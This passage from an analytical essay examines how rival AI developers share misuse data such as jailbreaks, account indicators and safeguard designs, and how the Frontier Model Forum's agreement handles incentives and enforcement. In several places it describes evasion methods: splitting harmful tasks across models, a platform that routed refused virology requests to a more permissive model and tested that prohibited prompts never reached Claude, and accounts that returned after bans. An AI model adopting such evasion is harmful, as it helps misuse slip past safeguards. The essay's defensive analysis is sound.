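The benefit to B also depends on how many weaknesses its model has. If the model has 200 universal jailbreaks, which is within the range that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, and A's warning lets B fix one, an attacker still has 199. So even if that jailbreak has a high transfer rate, the loss that B avoids, h, could be close to zero. If each example instead led to a filter that blocked 20 of the 200, ten well-chosen examples could block them all. The value of sharing jailbreaks therefore depends heavily on how far a fix generalises, which *Rapid Response* tried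 to measure.

Behaviour patterns may generalise better than individual prompts. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the patterns it found to improve its classifiers and its detection of high-risk users. It found that the most dangerous users stood out less for their technical skill than for how they organised AI models to work together. That description contains no customer data and would probably still be useful after all the accounts in the study no longer existed.

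### Operations that use several developers' models

A developer's safeguards can work perfectly and still miss an operation if the harmful part takes place elsewhere. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers divided harmful tasks between models. The combinations produced malicious code, manipulative tweets and explicit images much more often than either model alone, and the researchers didn't have to get past any safeguards. Each developer would have seen only requests that its model was right to answer.

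Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a real operation of this kind. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users. A small model from another company suggested replies for paid workers to send and scored the attractiveness of faces. An image-editing model produced profile pictures. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor how the studio made money from it was visible within a conversation. The company behind the image model would have had even less reason to be suspicious.

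An invented example shows how much a combined view could add. Suppose a million businesses use the models of both A and B, and 100 of them run dating scams. Every scammer uses A's model to make faces and B's to play characters. One honest business in a hundred makes faces, one in a hundred creates characters, and doing one makes a business no more likely to do the other. A sees about 10,100 businesses making faces, and only 1% of them are scammers. B is in the same position with characters. But only about 200 businesses do both, and half of those are scammers. (In reality, honest companion apps and game studios often need both, so the improvement would be smaller.)

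A would have to show B the names of about 10,000 honest customers to find those 200 businesses by comparing lists. That is close to indiscriminate pooling and would leak a lot of customer information. A developer that already suspects someone would disclose much less by sharing that operator's details and asking others to look. Anthropic did this with the dating apps, sending the relevant findings to the other AI companies involved. This approach works only if at least one developer sees enough to become suspicious.

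A developer sometimes sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian influence operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. They may have used another company's model for that, or written it themselves. In a fake-news operation in Bangladesh, Claude wrote at least 1,500 descriptions of images that it could not create itself. Anthropic thinks the operator probably took them to other companies' models. A developer that received one of those descriptions would not have seen the false story that went with it.

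Security companies can sometimes see more than any developer. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Cisco Talos, a security research group, had collected from attackers' computers. The attackers used tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and a log from one machine could show how someone used several of them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from November, also covers misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools. Developers can therefore learn about some of these operations without a data-sharing agreement, which lowers the transfer rate of the data they do share.

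### How quickly shared data go stale

In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. One request was for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Claude's classifiers blocked it. The platform's developer then set up the platform to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and wrote a test that failed if a prohibited prompt reached Claude. Learning about a jailbreak would have been little use to the competitor, because the platform's developer had picked the competitor's model for being more permissive. The competitor needed to know who was sending the requests.

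Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and was using new subscriptions under new identities within weeks. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. A rival that received the names of the banned accounts would have had to act fast.

If an account name loses half its value every three days, a developer that searches its logs the day after a warning gets about 80% of the original value, while one that takes two weeks gets about 4%. At that rate, sharing such data in a monthly report would be almost pointless, although descriptions of how an operation works should stay useful for longer.

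Jailbreaks probably become outdated more slowly, because they mainly stop working when the model changes. In Chang and colleagues' study, about 39% of reliable jailbreaks were no longer reliable on a model pretrained again on the same data and given identical safety training. Some prompts that failed on the old model will work on the new one. A developer should therefore rerun every shared jailbreak it has on each new model, including those its previous model resisted.

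Indicators also produce false alarms. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group that was building software for an armed drone swarm, but the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Another account, which someone used to draft a grant application on poxviruses, belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A rival that blocked everyone who matched these indicators would stop some harmless work and could cut off innocent users.

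### Whether the recipient would have found it anyway

The nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report give a rough idea of how often a developer learns about misuse from a rival. Anthropic found seven through its own investigations and detection systems. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries, led it to one in the Central African Republic. It found the ninth, in Kenya, after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who had returned to misusing OpenAI's models. The Kenyan operator used Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50 and make them look like spontaneous public opinion.

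The Kenyan case shows that a warning can lead one developer to an operation on its own platform. The stakes were low, since Anthropic found no sign that the tweets had reached real people beyond the operation's own network. One in nine of Anthropic's published discoveries came from a rival's tip, but that fraction is not an estimate of τ, which is the share of a rival's warnings that reveal something Anthropic would have missed. Estimating τ would require knowing how many tips led nowhere and how many of the operations found through tips Anthropic would have found a little later without them.

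Developers could probably find some accounts easily without shared data. Nearly all the accounts in the dating-app case belonged to networks that resell access to AI models, and Anthropic says its general systems for detecting account abuse often catch such accounts. Another developer with similar systems might have caught them too.

A's jailbreak data may add little to B's protection, because attackers can build many jailbreaks from simple public techniques and B's testers could find those themselves. But if there are hundreds, B's testers may find many and still miss the one that A knows about.

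Developers could estimate how much their data would protect each other with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose developer A has found 100 jailbreaks that work on both its own model and developer B's, B has independently found 80, and 20 are on both lists. Then 80 of A's 100 jailbreaks would be new to B. The overlap also suggests that about 400 such jailbreaks exist (100 × 80 ÷ 20), or more if both teams tend to find the easiest ones first. A neutral third party could compare the lists without showing either developer the other's.

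### Plausible transfer rates

For jailbreaks, a transfer rate between 0.1 and 0.5 seems reasonable. The rate would be about 0.5 if Chang and colleagues' 59% applies and the recipient would have found few of the jailbreaks itself. It would be 0.1 if only 20% carry over between frontier models and the recipient would have found half of those. These are judgements, because nobody has published either figure for frontier models.

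| Kind of data | Plausible transfer rate | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak examples | 0.1 to 0.5 | Carry-over between current frontier models |
| Indicators sent to a developer whose model the attacker is known to use | Probably high for a few days | How often the recipient had already spotted the attacker |
| Indicators sent to every developer | Unknown | The share of banned users who are active elsewhere |
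| Flagged conversations | Depends on the jailbreaks and indicators they contain | Whether the rest of the conversation adds protection |
| Findings about dangerous capabilities | Unknown | How often rivals' own tests find the same capability |
| Safeguard designs | Unknown | How well a design works on another developer's model |

Most of the range for the share of jailbreaks that carry over is above the one-in-eight threshold for an even swap. If 59% carry over, the swap is worthwhile unless the recipient would have found more than about 79% of them anyway. If only 20% carry over, that limit falls to about 38%.

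The value of sharing indicators is harder to judge because the average could be misleading. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that some attackers use several models, but it didn't say what proportion do. If 5% do, sending every indicator to every rival would be a waste in nearly every case, though a warning to the right company could be very valuable.

Developers that already exchange jailbreaks could measure τ with almost no extra work by recording whether each jailbreak they receive worked on their model and whether they already knew about it.

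## What frontier developers share and whether the arrangement can hold

The best-documented exchange of misuse data between rival developers takes place through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' lawyers and technical experts spent about a year working out what the companies could tell each other, and all six had signed the agreement by March 2025. The Forum had already arranged some briefings for researchers at member companies on work that other members were publishing, including OpenAI's reports on threat actors and several jailbreaks from Anthropic.

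The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (slipping harmful examples into a model's training data). Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share the names of possible attackers, their methods and technical indicators. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon.

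These definitions leave out a lot of misuse. The Cambodian scam network that OpenAI banned was using ChatGPT much as an ordinary customer would, so it's hard to call that unauthorised access or manipulation. The Forum also limits sharing to key risks to national security and public safety, which probably excludes romance scams and may exclude small influence operations. OpenAI may have been acting outside the agreement when it passed on the tip that led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation.

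### How the agreement selects

Scope is one of three ways the agreement is selective. The Forum concentrates on the gravest risks, which keeps out most of the bulky, revealing data that made pooling unattractive in the two-developer model. This focus also favours items for which the spillover loss, e, is high. A chatbot that helps with a chemical attack could lead to regulation of every developer, whereas helping with a romance scam embarrasses only the company that made the chatbot. In the two-developer model, a high enough e gave A a reason to share a narrow item with B even if B gave nothing in return, so the agreement covers the items that members have most reason to give away.

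The second limit is membership, since only the six companies receive the data. Each company knows who its partners are, and a jailbreak has fewer places to leak from. But developers outside the Forum stay exposed to the jailbreaks its members share.

The third limit is on use. In its May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine things that a recipient may do with shared information:

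| Permitted use | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Better detection systems, indicators and profiles of threat actors |
| Safe development of models | Safety-specific training, including synthetic data for fine-tuning to close known safety gaps |
| Incident response | Planning procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Benchmarks and simulated attacks that look for safety and security risks |
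| Safeguards | Defences against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Research on AI safety, including support for independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection | Systems that spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems |

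A recipient may look for weaknesses in "an organization's own systems", so B could try A's jailbreak on its own model but couldn't use it to attack C's under that heading. No heading covers marketing, pricing or general product improvements.

The most delicate permission is for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose A sends B 20 prompts that get a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. B could have another model write several thousand variations, pair each with a refusal, and fine-tune on this synthetic data to close the safety gap. But B would also want to include harmless biology questions with full answers, because otherwise its model might start refusing students. Training on those makes the model more useful as well as safer, so even an honest engineer could struggle to say where the safety work ends. If the harmless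 answers came from A's model, B would be distilling that model on a small scale.

A limit on use still helps if the developer sharing the data believes the limit will be followed. In the two-developer model, sharing the raw log gave the pair a benefit of 4 but caused a loss from leakage of 8. If B could use the log only for safety, that loss might fall to 3, and sharing the log would leave the two companies better off by 1 in total.

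The three limits restrict what members may share, with whom and for what purpose, but none of them requires anyone to share anything. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's rules, by contrast, specify exactly whose data is shared. The Forum's agreement protects members well against indiscriminate pooling, but it would also allow six companies to sign, attend the meetings and send each other almost nothing.

### What the Forum says it has achieved

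The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. In the May brief, it made a slightly stronger claim, crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

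The Forum has not published a figure for any of this, so a repository could hold 50 jailbreaks or 50,000, and they could be new or years old. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The Forum's later accounts added examples, but no counts, no comparison of attack success before and after a fix, and no case in which a named company blocked a named attack because a rival had warned it.

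A company may have good reason not to reveal how many of its rivals' jailbreaks worked on its model, but the Forum could publish totals for all six members. If members had received 400 jailbreaks, and 70 of those had worked on the recipient's model and been new to it, outsiders would know that the transfer rate was at most 0.175. (It could be lower, because the recipient might have found some of the 70 soon afterwards anyway.) The Forum's claim that sharing has led to improvements is plausible, but its members fund the Forum, and outsiders currently can't tell how much those members share.

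In February, the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May, it said it was still working on expansion. By September, its *Publications* listed no announcement of such a pilot and no update on the exchange since the May brief.

Expansion would be awkward for the members with the strongest safeguards. SpaceXAI, for example, is not a member, and its Grok 4.5 did badly in FAR.AI's tests. It might have little to offer Anthropic in return for the jailbreaks Anthropic shares, even though companies like it should receive them for the public's sake.

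### Other exchanges between rivals

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than Claude did, although it judged that o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models.

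When company A tests company B's model, any weakness it finds is certainly in that model, whereas a jailbreak that A found on its own model may not work on B's. B also doesn't have to trust A to be candid about its own failures, since A is reporting on B's. Both companies gained some credibility, and customers and outside researchers could read the findings, unlike anything shared privately through the Forum. The exercise was still selective, because the two companies chose which models and tests to include, and neither had to publish a result that it found too embarrassing or too dangerous.

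It also required each company to give a competitor access to its product for a particular purpose, and such limits can be hard to enforce. Around the same time, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tool in breach of its terms. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. It could, in effect, limit how a rival used Claude because it ran the servers and could monitor that use, but a company can't monitor how a rival uses a file of jailbreaks it has sent by email.

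Distillation led more of the rivals to cooperate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models in breach of their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), a shorter version of the same story, reported that US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year.

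Developers have a much clearer interest in sharing here than they do with jailbreaks. If a Chinese company makes a cheap imitation of B's model, the imitation competes with A as well. Suppose it would cost A 8 in lost sales, while A would gain only 1 from B's troubles. With a transfer rate of 0.5 and a leakage cost of 1, A gains 2.5 by warning B even if B gives nothing in return, so the exchange hardly needs enforcing.

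The public's interest is more mixed. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's executive director told a US congressional subcommittee that distillation is a security threat because copied models tend to lack safeguards. That concern is serious, particularly when anyone can download the copy for free. But stopping distillation also hurts customers who would have bought the cheaper model, and the companies would have had a motive to share this information even if the copies were safe. The distillation exchange is therefore good evidence that rivals can cooperate against a common competitor, but weaker evidence that they will cooperate when only the public is harmed or when one of them would gain from another's embarrassment.

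The most ambitious proposal would go beyond exchanging data. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The body would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027.

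Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Li Jia (李佳) gives a fuller account of The Information's reporting in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not settled whether the body should also test models itself. Some members thought the US government's testing centre might lack the resources to keep up.

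The three developers first wanted a body with federal involvement. The White House drafted an order, but it stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation, and officials told the developers to agree on standards among themselves first. Designing the body themselves would reduce some of their uncertainty and give them a large say in which models count as "frontier". Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be among the first to have their models assessed, though the standards could apply to them later. Some people in the industry told The Information that they feared a new barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers, who would struggle to take part in writing the rules. Someone who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to public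 concern.

The proposal matters for the exchange of misuse data mainly because it includes incident rules and certified auditors, which the Forum's agreement appears to lack. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body's enforcement powers had not been set out. FINRA can fine or expel a broker, and expulsion is a serious penalty because American law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to be members. A developer expelled from a voluntary AI body could still sell its models.

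### Why members might keep sharing

The Forum has not publicly described any quotas, audits, penalties or payments between members as part of the agreement. Meserole calls it a voluntary "side agreement" that all six members have joined. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full text isn't public, so outsiders can't check how it will be enforced, "if at all". The unpublished terms may include a penalty. If they don't, members will stay honest only if they have their own reasons to continue the arrangement.

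The reasons to withhold data can be strong. In the two-developer model, an even swap of narrow items is worth 3 to each side. A developer that takes its rival's item and sends nothing back gets 5, while the rival loses 2. If they swap only once, each does better by sending nothing, whatever the other does. But if they expect to swap again, a developer that sends nothing could lose the benefits of future swaps.

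Suppose the two developers swap data once a month, and after each month the exchange has a probability δ of still being worth having. Honest sharing is then worth 3/(1 − δ) to each developer over time. A developer that always withholds gets 5 a month until its rival notices and stops sending. If the rival has a probability q of noticing each month, withholding is worth 5/(1 − δ(1 − q)). Honest sharing is worth at least as much as withholding if q is at least 2(1 − δ)/(3δ).

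| Chance that the exchange is still worth having next month | Monthly chance of detection needed to deter withholding |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 7.4% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 40% | 100% |

If the companies expect a long relationship, even a small risk of detection is enough to deter withholding. If δ is below 40%, no amount of monitoring can deter it, because one month's gain from withholding is worth more than all the later benefits of sharing. A developer might well set δ low if it thought it would soon leave its rivals behind or a new law would soon replace the Forum. If q, the chance of detection, is zero, a developer always gains by withholding, however long the relationship lasts.

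Members that cheat also put their other dealings with each other at risk. Amazon and Google both sell access to Anthropic's models, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's, so a quarrel over jailbreaks could harm more valuable business. The agreement also brings together the technical teams that work on these risks, who may care more about stopping an attack and about their standing with their counterparts than about which company wins a contract.

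Retaliation could, however, harm people outside both companies. If B stops sharing and A responds by withholding a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, the victims may have no connection to either developer. A probably wouldn't do it, and B knows that. The threat to stop sharing is therefore not very credible for the most dangerous items, but it's also less necessary, because each developer already has its own reasons to prevent a disaster at the other. Developers are most tempted to withhold jailbreaks that would embarrass a rival but wouldn't alarm anyone enough to regulate the industry.

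In a group of six, ending the whole exchange whenever one company cheats would also punish the five honest ones. Cutting off only the cheater would be better, but the others have to know which company it is.

### Spotting what a member holds back

Counting contributions can expose a member that withholds many of its finds, but it may miss one that withholds only the best. Suppose an honest member sends an average of four useful jailbreaks a month, varying by chance. It will send two or fewer in about one month out of four, so a single low month is no evidence of withholding. Over a year, a member that held back half of its finds would send about 24 instead of 48, a difference that chance would almost never explain. But a member that held back only its best tenth, which might contain most of the value, would still send about 43, and an honest member would send that few or fewer in roughly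 one year out of four.

A member can also pad its contributions with worthless material. Sharing a jailbreak copied from a public website gives up no advantage, since every rival could have found it already. The Forum's brief warns of "low-value noise", meaning information that arrives without context or clear relevance, and Meserole told Congress that exchanges should focus on signal rather than volume. The swings in the US government's indicator programme support this advice, but following it requires somebody to decide which information counts as signal.

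The recipient, B, is in the best position to judge a jailbreak that A shares, because it can try the jailbreak on its own model and check whether it already knew about it. But B might prefer to say that it already knew, because admitting that the jailbreak was new would concede that B owes something in return. Admitting that it worked would also reveal a weakness to a competitor. Even an honest low score could mean only that B has excellent safeguards, which isn't A's fault.

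One remedy uses hashing, which turns a piece of text into a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the text. Each developer could deposit a dated fingerprint of every jailbreak with the Forum on the day it found the jailbreak. If B later claimed to have already known about A's jailbreak, it would have to produce its own version, which the Forum could check against B's earlier deposit. This would stop B from falsely claiming prior knowledge, but B could still keep a jailbreak out of the system altogether, because its deposits can't prove that it has no others.

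Developers could also find shared attackers without exchanging full lists by using private set intersection, a group of cryptographic methods that reveal only the entries on both lists. In the earlier example of dating scams, A and B could compare account details and learn which 200 businesses used both companies' models, and little else. Ordinary hashing isn't safe enough for this. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 network addresses, so a recipient could hash every one and recover the addresses on the other company's list by finding the hashes that match.

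Even these methods need an exact match, so an attacker can avoid a match by opening a new account or moving one comma in a jailbreak. They also rely on each developer submitting an honest list. B could add the names of companies it would like as customers and learn from the matches which of them A already serves. An intermediary could cap the number of entries, or it could require evidence of misuse for each one, though it would then have to see some of that evidence.

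### What an intermediary can do

The Forum already acts as an intermediary. It says its legal and technical systems allow confidential exchange while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. An organisation in that position could remove customers' details, withhold a jailbreak until its discoverer has fixed it, and send each item only to the members it affects. It could also hide who found each item. Sharing would then reveal less to B, which would learn that some company's model had a weakness but not whose.

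However, anonymity makes it harder for members to hold each other accountable. If B doesn't know which items came from A, it can't reward A for good ones or stop sharing with A over bad ones. The intermediary would have to track what each member contributes and be willing to confront any that fell behind. A body funded by all six of its members might be reluctant to do that. A single store of everyone's jailbreaks would also be a good target for thieves, as the leaks at CERT suggest.

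Payment could help when one developer finds far more than the others. In the two-developer model, a price between 2 and 5 for a narrow item leaves both sides better off. An intermediary could also let a developer sell a jailbreak without first revealing it to the buyer, B. The intermediary would test the prompt on B's model, check it against the fingerprints B had deposited, and charge B only if the jailbreak worked and was new.

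If developers were paid for each jailbreak they shared, a seller could split one technique into ten variations and bill for each, or delay reporting a weakness until it became more valuable. Paying by severity would reduce the splitting but cause more disputes over severity scores. Sellers would also still choose what to sell, and a developer that expects to gain 12 from its rival's failure won't sell the warning for 5.

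### Breaches nobody can see

A developer can breach the use limits without leaving any trace, whereas withholding data leaves a gap that partners might notice. If B's engineers read a report on how A's model plans a cyberattack and borrow an idea for their next model, A won't see their internal discussions, and even B's managers may not know what happened.

Some breaches are easier to catch. A could put a different harmless, invented phrase in each recipient's files. If a file turned up on a hacking forum, the phrase would show whose copy had leaked. If B trained on the file, B's model might be able to complete the phrase, although B could delete it first. Even a completed phrase would not necessarily show a breach, because B may legitimately use some shared data for safety training. B could also restrict the files to a small safety team and keep a record of who opened them. That works well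 for lists of suspicious accounts but less well for fine-tuning, because the people who train a model to refuse dangerous requests often have to work closely with the people who make it more capable.

An auditor could check such records and look for withheld jailbreaks. If a developer's testers have logged 200 serious findings and the company has withheld 20 of them from its partners, an auditor who picks 20 entries at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one that the company should have shared. If the company withheld only one, the chance falls to 10%. The auditor would also need a way to learn about findings that never reached the log, such as talking to staff in confidence.

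The Forum's agreement is voluntary, so a member that keeps a jailbreak to itself hasn't broken any promise, as far as outsiders can tell. For an audit of withholding to be meaningful, members would first have to accept a rule, such as sharing, within a fixed number of days, everything that scores 3 or more on Anthropic's draft severity scale. Recipients accept limits on how they use the data as a condition of receiving it, so an auditor could start by checking those limits while sharing remains voluntary.

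It would then matter who sees the auditor's findings. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company must notify an authority, and told a US government workshop in May 2026 that it plays no part in mandatory reporting. The Forum's issue brief warns that if taking part in an exchange exposes a company to reporting requirements, the company "will rationally limit what they share". The reasoning is sound, although the view also suits the Forum's interests as an industry body. An auditor who passed every shared jailbreak to a regulator would give developers a reason to share fewer of them. Reporting only whether each company had kept to the rules, and keeping the jailbreaks confidential, would still deter cheating but discourage sharing much less.

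## Where competition over capabilities breaks the analogy

An agreement that every member honours could still do harm if the shared data speed up the race to build stronger models. The two firms on Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's street are not in such a race. They sell the same products before and after sharing, and knowing where a customer lives doesn't help them improve those products. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, and their knowledge of misuse affects how good the next model is, when they can release it, and how hard their rivals work to catch up.

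### When safety data teach capability

Suppose developer A writes 500 tasks that test whether a model can break into a company's network, and a program that checks each attempt. A shares the set with developer B so that B can test its own models for the same skill. But B could also use it for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training needs hard tasks that can be checked automatically, so a good test of a dangerous skill is also a good way to teach it.

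A tester who gives up early will underestimate a model, so A's notes on how it ran the test might record which tools the model had, how many attempts it made and how the testers divided the work. B's product team could also use these notes to get better results from the model it sells.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some of the best evidence that risk and capability are hard to separate. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to a lot of private data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic chose what to redact and had a reason to redact more than necessary. The subject was also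 unusually close to capabilities, so the assessment contained more that a rival could use than an assessment of romance scams would have.

Even a summary statistic can reveal a lot. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used the scores of 13 models to calculate that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Their best-fitting line puts the change in February 2026. A rival could do the same calculation and conclude that OpenAI had found something around then worth looking for.

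Hints like this are valuable if progress depends mostly on ideas. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. A rival that learns of a better training method from a careless sentence in a safety document can benefit without building another data centre.

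Keeping the scope narrow and limiting what recipients do with the data, the usual reply to this concern, works fairly well for files but less well for what staff remember. The Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses tries to set such limits. If B never trains on A's 500 tasks, its model doesn't learn from them, and if B breaks the rule, it can retrain the model without them at some expense. But an engineer who has read that A's model succeeded only after A gave it a certain kind of memory will remember this the next time her own model gets stuck. No published study seems to have tested whether a research team can set aside what it has read about a rival's model. This would be hard to test because an engineer may not know where she got an idea.

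It's safer to show the most sensitive material to people who don't build models than to rivals. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rivals could read about that partial disagreement without seeing the evidence behind it. But a rival can't fix its own model just by reading an assessment of Anthropic's, so the evaluator would also have to tell the rival which danger to test for.

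In the two-developer model, an equal swap of know-how needn't lower profits. But it could harm the public if stronger models arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe, and the exchange itself could fail if developers care about who is ahead.

### Safety as a selling point

Better safeguards can also make a product more attractive. A more accurate classifier blocks fewer harmless requests, and a company choosing a model for its customer service may pay extra for one that is hard to trick. If A has better safeguards than B, sharing them with B may remove a reason for customers to choose A.

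Hotelling's street shows how this affects profits. Suppose every customer values A's product $48 more than B's because of A's safeguards, crossing the street still costs $64, and neither firm has customer data.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguard design | $80 | $48 | $50 | $18 |
| A gives the design to B | $64 | $64 | $32 | $32 |

A loses $18 and B gains only $14, so B can't pay A enough to make the deal worthwhile for both. If the lead is worth g to each customer and both firms still have customers, giving it away lowers their combined profit by g²/9t. Every customer gains at least $16, and the average gain is $23. Pooling customer data indiscriminately has a similar effect, but when A gives away its lead, it can't limit the loss by choosing which customers to include.

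A trade could solve this problem. If A is better at blocking cyberattacks, B is better at blocking requests about pathogens, and customers value the two equally, neither is ahead before or after the trade, and neither loses profit.

It is unclear how much customers care about safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says a similar dynamic "sometimes" exists for customers, which is a much weaker claim than the one he makes about recruitment.

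He also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If customers rewarded every safety measure, Anthropic would have had less revenue to give up. Buyers probably notice when a model wrongly refuses fewer requests and the service stays online, but not whether the model refuses to help plan a biological weapon, because none of them would ever ask it to.

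Even praise from job candidates may overstate the demand for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates might praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much recruits care about it.

The evidence that safety affects release dates is stronger. Anthropic restored Fable 5 only after building a classifier for the technique in Amazon's report. By the time of his November essay, Amodei had paused the general release of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improved. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay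 very substantial, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If A is 13 weeks ahead of B and gives B safeguards that save B six weeks, A's lead shrinks to seven weeks.

Amodei's strategy nevertheless depends on sharing safety work, because he wants other companies to adopt Anthropic's published innovations. A developer that publishes first can still get credit from recruits and customers after its rivals catch up. It can also share jailbreaks but keep its safeguard designs private. A rival then learns about the weakness but has to build and test its own fix, so the developer gives up less of its lead.

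### When developers spend safety on speed

If B receives A's safeguards and its next model becomes less dangerous, B might release that model earlier, or release a stronger one that it would otherwise have held back. Economists call this risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that it can leave everyone in more danger than before.

In the model, two states race to deploy a powerful technology. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level after each round. In each round, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it has reached level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster that hits both. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it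 safely.

The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, lies between 0 and 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for safer technology, but also worries that its rival will deploy first.

In one of the paper's examples, e is 0.3, and one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. The table's first column gives the chance of a disaster when a state below level 3 deploys its most powerful version. The weaker version carries a fixed 5% risk. The last column follows from the example's other settings.

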